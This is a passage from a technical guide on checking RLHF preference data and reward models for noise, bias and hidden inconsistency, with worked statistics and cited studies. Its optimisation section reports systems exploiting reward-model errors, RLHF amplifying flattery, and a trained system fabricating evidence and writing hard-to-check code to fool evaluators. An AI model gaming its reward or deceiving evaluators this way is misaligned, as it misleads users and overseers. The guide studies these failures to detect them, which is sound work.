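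A developer could create loops fairly cheaply by having the same three systems answer every prompt and collecting one label per pair, each from a different annotator. Some triples will be cyclic by chance, but under the Bradley–Terry model the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is exactly as likely as its reverse, whatever the rewards on that prompt, because the ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the loop's total log odds, which is zero.

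The developer can therefore count the cycles in each direction over many prompts. With log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, about 21% of triples would be cyclic in one direction and 3% in the other, so 50 prompts would usually be enough to detect the difference. The count misses inconsistencies that run in opposite directions on different prompts, because they cancel out.

### When the formula is wrong but the ranking is right

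The loop sum can be nonzero even when all annotators want the same things. If everyone shares the rewards 2, 1 and 0 but 10% of labels are flipped, the loop sum is 0.14. To distinguish flipped labels from comparisons that no single reward can explain, a developer needs a test that doesn't assume the logistic curve.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single reward can explain a set of comparisons. Suppose each option has a single score and choices vary only because of random noise, which follows the same distribution for every option. Then if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The flipped labels pass this test, but the example with uneven attention fails it because B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. The researchers tested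 choices made by language models, not human annotators, and found more violations than chance would explain in every model and dataset (p < 0.01).

A dataset can also pass a test just because it is small. To avoid this, Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, assumes that the majorities are inconsistent and rejects this only if the votes clearly show that the majorities form a ranking. In the example with uneven attention, that would take a little over 100 votes on each pair, because A gets only 60% of the votes against C and the data must clearly show that its share is above half.

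However, having consistent majorities is a much weaker condition than fitting a single reward. The majorities in that example form a ranking, but the log odds fail the loop test. Toyoda's test also requires many votes on every pair, and extending it to datasets with missing pairs is an open problem.

### Fitting a range of rewards to each response

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, fits a distribution of rewards to each response and needs neither loops nor repeated pairs. The version described earlier uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. In the other, the network assigns probabilities to several evenly spaced rewards for each response, so the distribution can have two peaks. Training maximizes the probability that a reward drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response.

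The $r^2$ measure then compares the variation between responses with the variation within them:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's reward equalled the option's number. Above 0.8, the reward was twice that number for half the population and zero for the other half. The method correctly fitted wide ranges only above 0.8, where people's rewards differed.

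With the normal version, $r^2$ on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. Mixing two criteria should lower $r^2$. If the two rewards were unrelated and equally spread out, averaging them would halve the variation between responses, and the lost half would become variation within responses. This would lower $r^2$ from an average of 0.83 to about 0.42. The actual figure of 0.53 suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness partly agree in these data.

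The ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response on 25% of adversarial prompts. The two versions that fit a range to each response did so on 31% and 32% of the prompts when the researchers scored each response by the mean of its range. Scoring by the 1st percentile, which penalises wide ranges, lowered these figures to 20% and 13%.

No particular value of $r^2$ shows that a single reward can't explain the comparisons. If three responses have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with $s=1$, one reward with ordinary random noise explains every choice, but $r^2$ is only 0.40. With means of 20, 10 and 0, it would be 0.99. A dataset of close pairs can therefore have a low $r^2$ without any hidden context, so a developer should compare $r^2$ between sets of responses that differ in quality by similar amounts.

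### Checking the predicted probabilities

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted chances match how often annotators make each choice. For example, annotators should choose the favoured response in about 70% of the comparisons where the model gives it a 70% chance. To measure this, a developer sorts held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes the expected calibration error:

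$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{N_m}{N}\left|\text{share chosen in bin }m-\text{average prediction in bin }m\right|.$$

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so *RewardUQ* (2026) enters each comparison twice, with the order and label reversed the second time. The study reports calibration errors below 0.1 for reward models of two sizes. The errors are low partly because the researchers kept only training settings with an error below 0.05 on validation data. The smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made a clear prediction.

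A calibration check can reveal random flips. In the earlier example with correctness and formatting, 10% of labels were flipped, and the fitted reward was 2.2 for correctness and 3.9 for the full range of formatting. When a correct, perfectly formatted answer is compared with an incorrect, badly formatted one, the reward model predicts a 99.8% chance that the annotator will prefer the correct answer, but only 90% of labels will favour it. A plot of observed choices against predicted probabilities would level off at 90%.

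This check needs only held-out comparisons with one label each, but it is easy to pass. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can get a calibration error of zero by always predicting the overall average, which is 50% when comparisons are entered in both orders. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the label (1 or 0), detects this because such a model scores 0.25 and a useful one scores less. Accuracy would also detect it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate at picking the best of four responses, though the correlation was imperfect.

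Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. The fit to A, B and C predicts that A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The true figures are 60% and 88%, which have the same average of 74%, so a bin from 60% to 80% looks perfectly calibrated. These errors cancel because the fit always reproduces C's total losses. With five equal bins, the calibration error across the whole example is zero, even though the fit ranks the wrong option first. Ten bins would reveal the error for A against B, where the model predicts that A wins 47% of the time and the true figure is 60%.

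*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) fits a probability distribution over a set of ratings for each response, rather than a single reward, and argues that this makes the scores more reliable and better calibrated. It also shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case in which every response's reward follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape.

### Breaking errors down by annotator and order

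To find errors that cancel overall, a developer can look at groups of comparisons separately. Each comparison has a residual, which is 1 or 0 for whether the annotator chose $a$, minus the predicted chance. If the model is right, residuals average about zero in any group that the developer defines without looking at the labels. For a group of $N$ independent labels, the standard error of that average is

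$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

To check whether presentation order affects the choices, let $a$ be the response shown first. If 10,000 comparisons have an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. An average residual of 3 points would then be clear evidence that annotators favour the first response. This check is possible only if the developer recorded the order, which many public datasets leave out.

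If an annotator judges the same pair in both orders, the developer can measure that person's position habit directly. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) does this for graded answers. Let $y_{ij}$ be how strongly an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ when $i$ comes first, and $y_{ji}$ how strongly they prefer $j$ to $i$ when $j$ comes first. Without a position habit, the two numbers add up to zero, so half their sum, $(y_{ij}+y_{ji})/2$, is the bonus for coming first. Subtracting it keeps position from distorting either the ranking or the cyclic remainder.

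To check annotators, let $a$ be the response that the reward model favours. Suppose the model predicts that people will choose $a$ 75% of the time, but one annotator chooses it in only 52% of 200 comparisons. The standard error is about 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The annotator may be clicking at random or may have different preferences from the others, and the residuals don't show which. Letting $a$ be the longer response instead would show which annotators choose longer responses more often than the model predicts. Among 100 ordinary annotators, about five will be more than two standard errors off by chance, so the developer should confirm any surprising result on new labels. These checks require pseudonyms that link each annotator's labels, and averages from only 20 or 30 labels are very imprecise.

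### Refitting with a different mix of pairs

If one reward explains all the choices, the mix of pairs in the data doesn't affect the result once there are enough labels. A developer can test this without collecting new data by giving some comparisons more weight and fitting again. In the example with uneven attention, B leads A by 0.13 when all pairs count equally, but A leads by 0.09 when the comparisons of A with B count double. For a neural reward model, the developer should also retrain a few times with the original weights, because two training runs never give exactly the same rewards.

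Tang and colleagues show that the mix of compared pairs matters even when the options have a clear order, meaning that a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. With enough data, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers this order if all pairs are equally common, but with an uneven mix it can get the order wrong however many comparisons there are.

Uneven mixes of comparisons can often change the ranking, at least outside human preference data. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied language models trained to predict outcomes, with pairs drawn mostly from the model's own predictions. The order under Bradley–Terry training differed from the Borda count order in 107 of 153 conditions. In the reanalysis of Pew surveys, which covered human opinions, a different mix could change the ranking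 on a fifth of questions.

Refitting with different weights on the comparisons is uninformative if the comparison graph has no loops and every option has its own reward, because the fit matches each pair's log odds exactly whatever the weights. A neural reward model's rewards do depend on these weights, because responses share features. If the rewards hardly change, that is reassuring only about the weightings the developer tried.

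### A bias that passes every test

A bonus that every annotator gives to the same option behaves like part of the reward, so the loop sums stay at zero. For example, if the intended rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but every annotator adds 3 to C's reward because it sounds confident, the comparisons fit rewards of 2, 1 and 3.

The fit ranks C first, with a reward of 3, and passes every check. The range of rewards for C is no wider than for A or B, because all annotators give it the same bonus for tone. The predicted probabilities match the choices, no annotator stands out, and changing the mix of pairs doesn't affect the result. Grouping the residuals by tone doesn't reveal the bonus, because the fitted reward already includes it. If only half the annotators gave C the bonus, the residuals would show two groups of annotators, but not which group was judging as the developer intended.

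## Checking the reward against the preferences it was meant to capture

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. If the same kind of annotators labelled both sets, the held-out labels have the same faults as the training labels, and a reward model that has learned those faults will predict the held-out labels more accurately. To find a shared bias, a developer has to compare the reward with judgements that people made under different conditions.

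### How a length bias can raise accuracy

Suppose every test pair has a longer and a shorter response. The longer one's true reward is higher by 3, higher by 1, lower by 1 or lower by 3, each in a quarter of the pairs. Ordinary annotators and careful reviewers both choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but ordinary annotators first add 2 to the longer response's reward.

| Longer response is | Ordinary annotators choosing it | Careful reviewers choosing it |
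|---|---|---|
| Better by 3 | 99% | 95% |
| Better by 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Worse by 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Worse by 3 | 27% | 5% |

A reward fitted to the ordinary labels includes the bonus for length, so it scores the longer response higher in the first three rows, while the intended reward does so only in the first two.

| Accuracy of | On ordinary labels | On careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the length bonus | 85% | 73% |
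| Intended reward | 74% | 84% |

A developer who chose between the two rewards by ordinary held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that preferring longer responses reproduces about 57% of the human labels in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A reward model can therefore beat chance without judging content. The figure doesn't measure length bias, though, because longer responses are sometimes better.

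### Writing down the intended preference

When reviewers and annotators disagree, the developer needs a written standard to decide who is right. It should cover whose judgement counts, what that person would know, and how to trade off qualities such as brevity and completeness. Fein and colleagues give a precise example for school maths. They allowed the reward to depend on length, as long as extra words never made a wrong answer score above a correct one. The developer can also use a standard this specific to choose which pairs to test.

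Clear instructions make the later checks more informative. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, unanimous agreement on whether answers were correct rose from 61% to 75% after the instructions were improved.

### Having people judge a sample again

The next check is to give a random sample of the comparisons to reviewers who have more time, sources to consult or relevant expertise. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a good procedure, although its data were not preferences. Two experts judged each example independently, in random order, without seeing the original label or a model's prediction. They then discussed the examples they disagreed on. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction, because one expert had missed a contradiction that the other pointed out.

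Reviewers will contradict many labels even if the original annotators made no systematic error, so the raw number of contradicted labels is not evidence of bias. When the reward gap is 1, two ordinary annotators disagree 39% of the time. The developer should also have new ordinary annotators label the same sample, to compare their choices with the reviewers'. In the length example, the new annotators would again choose the longer response 74% of the time, while careful reviewers would choose it 50% of the time. That difference is evidence of bias.

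Reviewers also need to judge both responses. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators checked 50 filtered examples from HH-RLHF and found that more than 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. An incorrect answer can still be the better of the two, so this doesn't mean that 40% of the labels were wrong. But it is a reason to let annotators reject both answers. According to the paper, Meta let annotators write their own answers when the existing ones were unsatisfactory.

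A separate sample should contain pairs on which ordinary annotators split almost evenly, because a serious flaw that few people notice can produce an even split. Finding such pairs requires several labels per pair. They are probably common, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Pairs to which the reward model gives a probability near 50% can be used instead and need no extra labels, but they leave out every pair on which the model is confidently wrong.

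When combining results, the developer has to weight each kind of pair by its share of the dataset. Suppose reviewers reverse the majority on 30% of near-even pairs and 5% of the others. If near-even pairs make up a fifth of the dataset, the overall rate is 10%. Pooling equal numbers of each kind would give 17.5%.

### How many careful labels to collect

If the reward model agrees with a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent careful labels, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

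$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 292 matches out of 400, the accuracy is 73% and the interval runs from 69% to 77%. That is enough to show that the 85% accuracy on ordinary labels was misleading. For a margin of $h$ on either side, the developer needs

$$n=\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

labels, or about 1,900 for a margin of 2 points.

Choosing between two reward models takes fewer labels, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. In the length example, the two rewards disagree on a quarter of pairs. If reviewers judge 100 of these, they should agree with the intended reward on about 73. The interval from 64% to 82% excludes an even split, so 100 labels are enough to choose between the rewards. Getting the same evidence from random pairs would take about 400 labels.

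These calculations assume independent labels. If four reviewers each judge 100 pairs and labels from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the margin grows from 4.4 points to 7.5. With forty reviewers judging ten pairs each, at the same correlation, it grows only to 4.7.

### Testing pairs that differ in one feature

Careful labels can show that the reward is wrong without showing why. To test a suspected cause, the developer can make two versions of a response that differ only in length, formatting or tone, then compare the reward model's scores with people's preferences.

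A language model asked to add a feature such as jargon to a response may also change the wording in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. They measured how often the reward model favoured the version with the feature, and how often its choice differed from the majority choice of three people.

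Both measurements are necessary. A reward model and a group of people could each favour the longer version half the time but never on the same pairs. The first measurement would then show no difference, while the second would show complete disagreement.

Across five features, the reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement arises because each majority came from only three people. If 60% of the population prefers the plain version of a pair, a majority of three will prefer it only 65% of the time, so even a reward model that always chose the more popular version would disagree with 35% of those majorities. The developer should use more people per pair or compare average preference shares instead of majorities.

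The disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when the reward models were also trained on pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature loses. The average difference between how often reward models and people favoured the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores changed little.

*DynaCF* (2026) takes one response from an existing comparison and removes surface features such as formatting or stock phrases. If the reward model scores the chosen response 0.8 higher than the other before the change and 0.3 lower afterwards, its ranking depended on those features. People may have preferred the response for the same reason, so the developer still needs human judgements of the edited version.

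Removing one feature can be hard even in a single sentence. In tests of gender bias, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) swapped pronouns, but using singular "they" also changed "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs. For pairs of unequal length, the study fitted

$$\log\frac{P(a\succ b)}{1-P(a\succ b)}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1(\text{length of }a-\text{length of }b).$$

The constant $\gamma_0$ gives the preference at equal length. On a test of utilitarian judgements, $\gamma_1$ was between 0.07 and 0.14 per token, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds of winning by two to four. Yet accuracy at equal length was within 3 points of ordinary accuracy, so a strong preference for length can have only a small effect on overall accuracy.

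A developer can also test for style bias using existing votes. *BiasReducer* (2026) selected 1,000 Arena votes in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. In the length example, the intended reward would rank 95% of such pairs correctly and the biased one 69%. But a reward that always favored the shorter response would rank them all correctly, so the developer also needs pairs that the longer response won. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods of removing length bias that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

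Swapping the order of the responses is a useful test only for annotators and AI judges that read both responses together, because a reward model that scores each response separately gives the same result in either order.

### Comparing errors across groups

A reward can have good average accuracy and still fail one group of people. Suppose one group supplied four fifths of the test labels, and the reward matches 82% of that group's choices but 62% of everyone else's. The reward's overall accuracy is then 78%.

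The lower figure could mean that the reward misses what the smaller group wants, or that the group's choices are hard to predict. Agreement within the group helps to separate these explanations. Let $A$ be the chance that two of its members make the same choice on a pair. If a pair splits $p$ to $1-p$ and $d=|2p-1|$, the members agree with probability $(1+d^2)/2$, while the best possible prediction is right with probability $(1+d)/2$. Since the average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, the accuracy of any single reward is at most

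$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If members of the smaller group agree 55% of the time, this limit is 66%, so a reward with 62% accuracy is close to the best possible. If they agree 85% of the time, the limit is 92%, and always predicting the group's majority choice would be right at least 85% of the time. A reward with 62% accuracy is then missing something on which the group largely agrees.

The two groups may have different preferences, or they may have read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that different preferences may call for personalised systems, while different readings call for better instructions. The developer can ask both groups a more specific question and see whether the difference disappears.

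Groups can also be defined by working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing work change which responses annotators prefer. The preferences of people working under the same conditions might then change in the same way, and agreement checks would miss it. No preference data supports this hypothesis yet. Datasets often have timestamps but rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator saw earlier. A developer who kept those records could compare the reward's errors at the start and end of a shift.

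### Checking again after optimisation

A reward model can score almost all ordinary responses correctly and still fail when a system searches for the highest score. Suppose 30% of a language model's responses flatter the user. The reward model gives every honest response a score of 1 and nine in ten flattering responses a score of 0, but it mistakenly gives the remaining flattering responses a score of 4. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 responses lowers the share of flattery to 12%. Choosing from 64 raises it to 86%, because the 64 usually include at least one overrated response. Only 6% of random pairs contain an overrated response, so accuracy on those pairs would barely reveal the problem.

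RLHF shows the same reversal. With a weight of 10 on the penalty for moving away from the original model, flattery falls slightly, to 29%. With a weight of 1, it rises to 50%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves the general result for best-of-N sampling. Let $g$ be 1 for a flattering response and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be the share of the original model's responses that score no higher. The change in flattery is

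$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,U^{N-1}\right).$$

As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring responses, so only they matter. A check after light optimisation can therefore be misleading about the effects of stronger optimisation. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed behaviour in every set-up.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, their accuracies differed by less than a point. The researchers used each to train the same language model, and the reward rose steadily both times. The language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following when trained with one reward model, but its results collapsed when trained with the other.

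The second reward model more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. In the paper's illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. Training on that judgement could produce more bullet points instead of more kindness. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gives no reasons to inspect, so its developer has to rely on matched pairs.

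Those results came from automated benchmarks, but *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that used human evaluators. After RLHF, their ratings of the system's performance rose by 9.4 points, while its actual performance fell by 1.8. A developer who relied only on ordinary annotators would have concluded that training had worked. The system had learned to fabricate evidence, make consistent but false arguments and write code that was hard to check.

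A useful check therefore compares reward scores with the judgments of ordinary annotators and careful reviewers, using responses to the same prompts from several stages of training. The people shouldn't know which version of the system wrote each response. If ordinary annotators see an improvement and careful reviewers don't, the system is probably exploiting a bias that annotators share. If only the reward rises, the system is probably exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

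Those mistakes become more likely as the system's responses become less like those in the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, for this reason, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. Its method repeatedly adjusts the reward model to be more accurate on the system's current responses, without new labels. The developer still needs people to judge some of those responses to find out whether an adjustment has worked.

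The number of comparisons also limits how far it makes sense to optimise. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the most reward that $M$ comparisons can gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the original. For best-of-N sampling, $K$ is about $\log N-1$ when $N$ is large. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify choosing from about ten times as many responses. This rule covers errors due to limited data. If annotators share a bias, more comparisons don't make stronger optimisation any safer. The experiments also used a large reward model as the judge, so they didn't test agreement with people.

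### What benchmark scores predict

Reward-model benchmarks predict best-of-N results much better than they predict RLHF results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test with 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task result was 0.87.

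They then ran RLHF with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 trained about equally good systems. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the system they were training, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

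Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 between reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks and results after RLHF. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also sound, the correlation rose above 0.92. But they had only a handful of reward models, and had trained some of them to do well on that stricter measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with RLHF results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of six reward models. If so, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

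*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) explains part of the gap between a learned reward's accuracy and the results of using it by treating the learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the learned reward orders 75% of random pairs correctly, but only half of any apparent gain from picking high scores is real. If the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as in the flattery example, there can be no real gain even at the same accuracy.

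### What response times and gaze add

Response times are easy to record and give some evidence of how strongly people feel. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing estimates that a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's direction and size together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is little information from one judgement, but it can add up over many.

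*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times helped most with strong preferences, where choices reveal little about how strong the preference is, and added little with weak ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a way to combine response times with choices so that small errors in the response-time model don't bias the reward.

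Longer text responses take longer to read and some people read faster than others, so the developer should compare the time a person spends on each pair with that person's usual time for the same number of words. If people split evenly on a pair and answered unusually quickly, they may not have looked closely, so the pair is a good candidate for careful review.

In Xing's data, one extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step in the true gap. People may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, so this doesn't prove that attention changed their choices. For text, eye tracking could show whether an annotator reached the paragraph with the mistake.

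### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The same symptom can have different causes that need opposite remedies. For example, giving an annotator's labels less weight is right if they click at random but wrong if they hold a minority view. The developer should run the test in the third column before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them | Data needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
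| Labels on a pair split almost evenly | Equal quality; a hidden flaw; lasting disagreement; no preference | Review with more evidence; repeat the question; offer "no preference" | Several labels per pair, some from the same people | Keep the gap small; give annotators the evidence; decide how to combine groups; leave out empty answers |
| Longer or more formatted responses score higher | They contain more; annotators like the style itself; the reward model exaggerates a weak tendency | Compare people's and the reward model's choices on matched pairs | Matched pairs with ordinary and careful labels | Leave real quality alone; correct labels with a trusted sample; add matched pairs to training |
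| The first response shown wins too often | Order habit; one system usually came first | Swap or randomise the order | Recorded order and source of each response | Randomise the order; include an order term in the fit |
| Accuracy is lower on careful labels than on ordinary ones | Shared bias; missed flaws; reviewers using another standard | Show annotators the reviewers' evidence; compare reasons with the written standard | A random sample that reviewers judged without seeing the labels | Retrain on corrected labels; improve the task; replace or instruct reviewers |
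| Accuracy is lower for one group | Noisy labels; different preferences; a different reading of the question | Measure agreement within the group; ask a more specific question | Group membership and several labels per pair | Improve label quality; fit separate rewards; rewrite the instructions |
| One annotator often contradicts the reward | Carelessness; reversed answers; a minority view; deliberate misreporting | Use known answers and repeats; look for contradictions limited to a few topics | A lasting pseudonym and enough labels from that person | Reduce the weight; reverse the labels; keep the minority view; limit each person's influence |
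| Even clear winners lose 10% of comparisons | Random flips; a firm minority | Ask the same people again; include pairs with obvious answers | Linked repeats and known answers | Correct for the flip rate; keep the minority's labels |
| Log odds around a loop don't sum to zero | Uneven attention; mixed preferences; random flips; selective lies | Review the pairs with more evidence; test each group separately; check known answers | Loops with many votes on each pair | Make differences easier to see; model the groups; correct for flips; remove dishonest labels |
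| Reward rises in training but careful reviewers see no improvement | Exploited human bias; exploited reward-model error | See whether ordinary annotators notice an improvement | New responses from several stages of training | Correct the biased labels; label new responses and optimise less |
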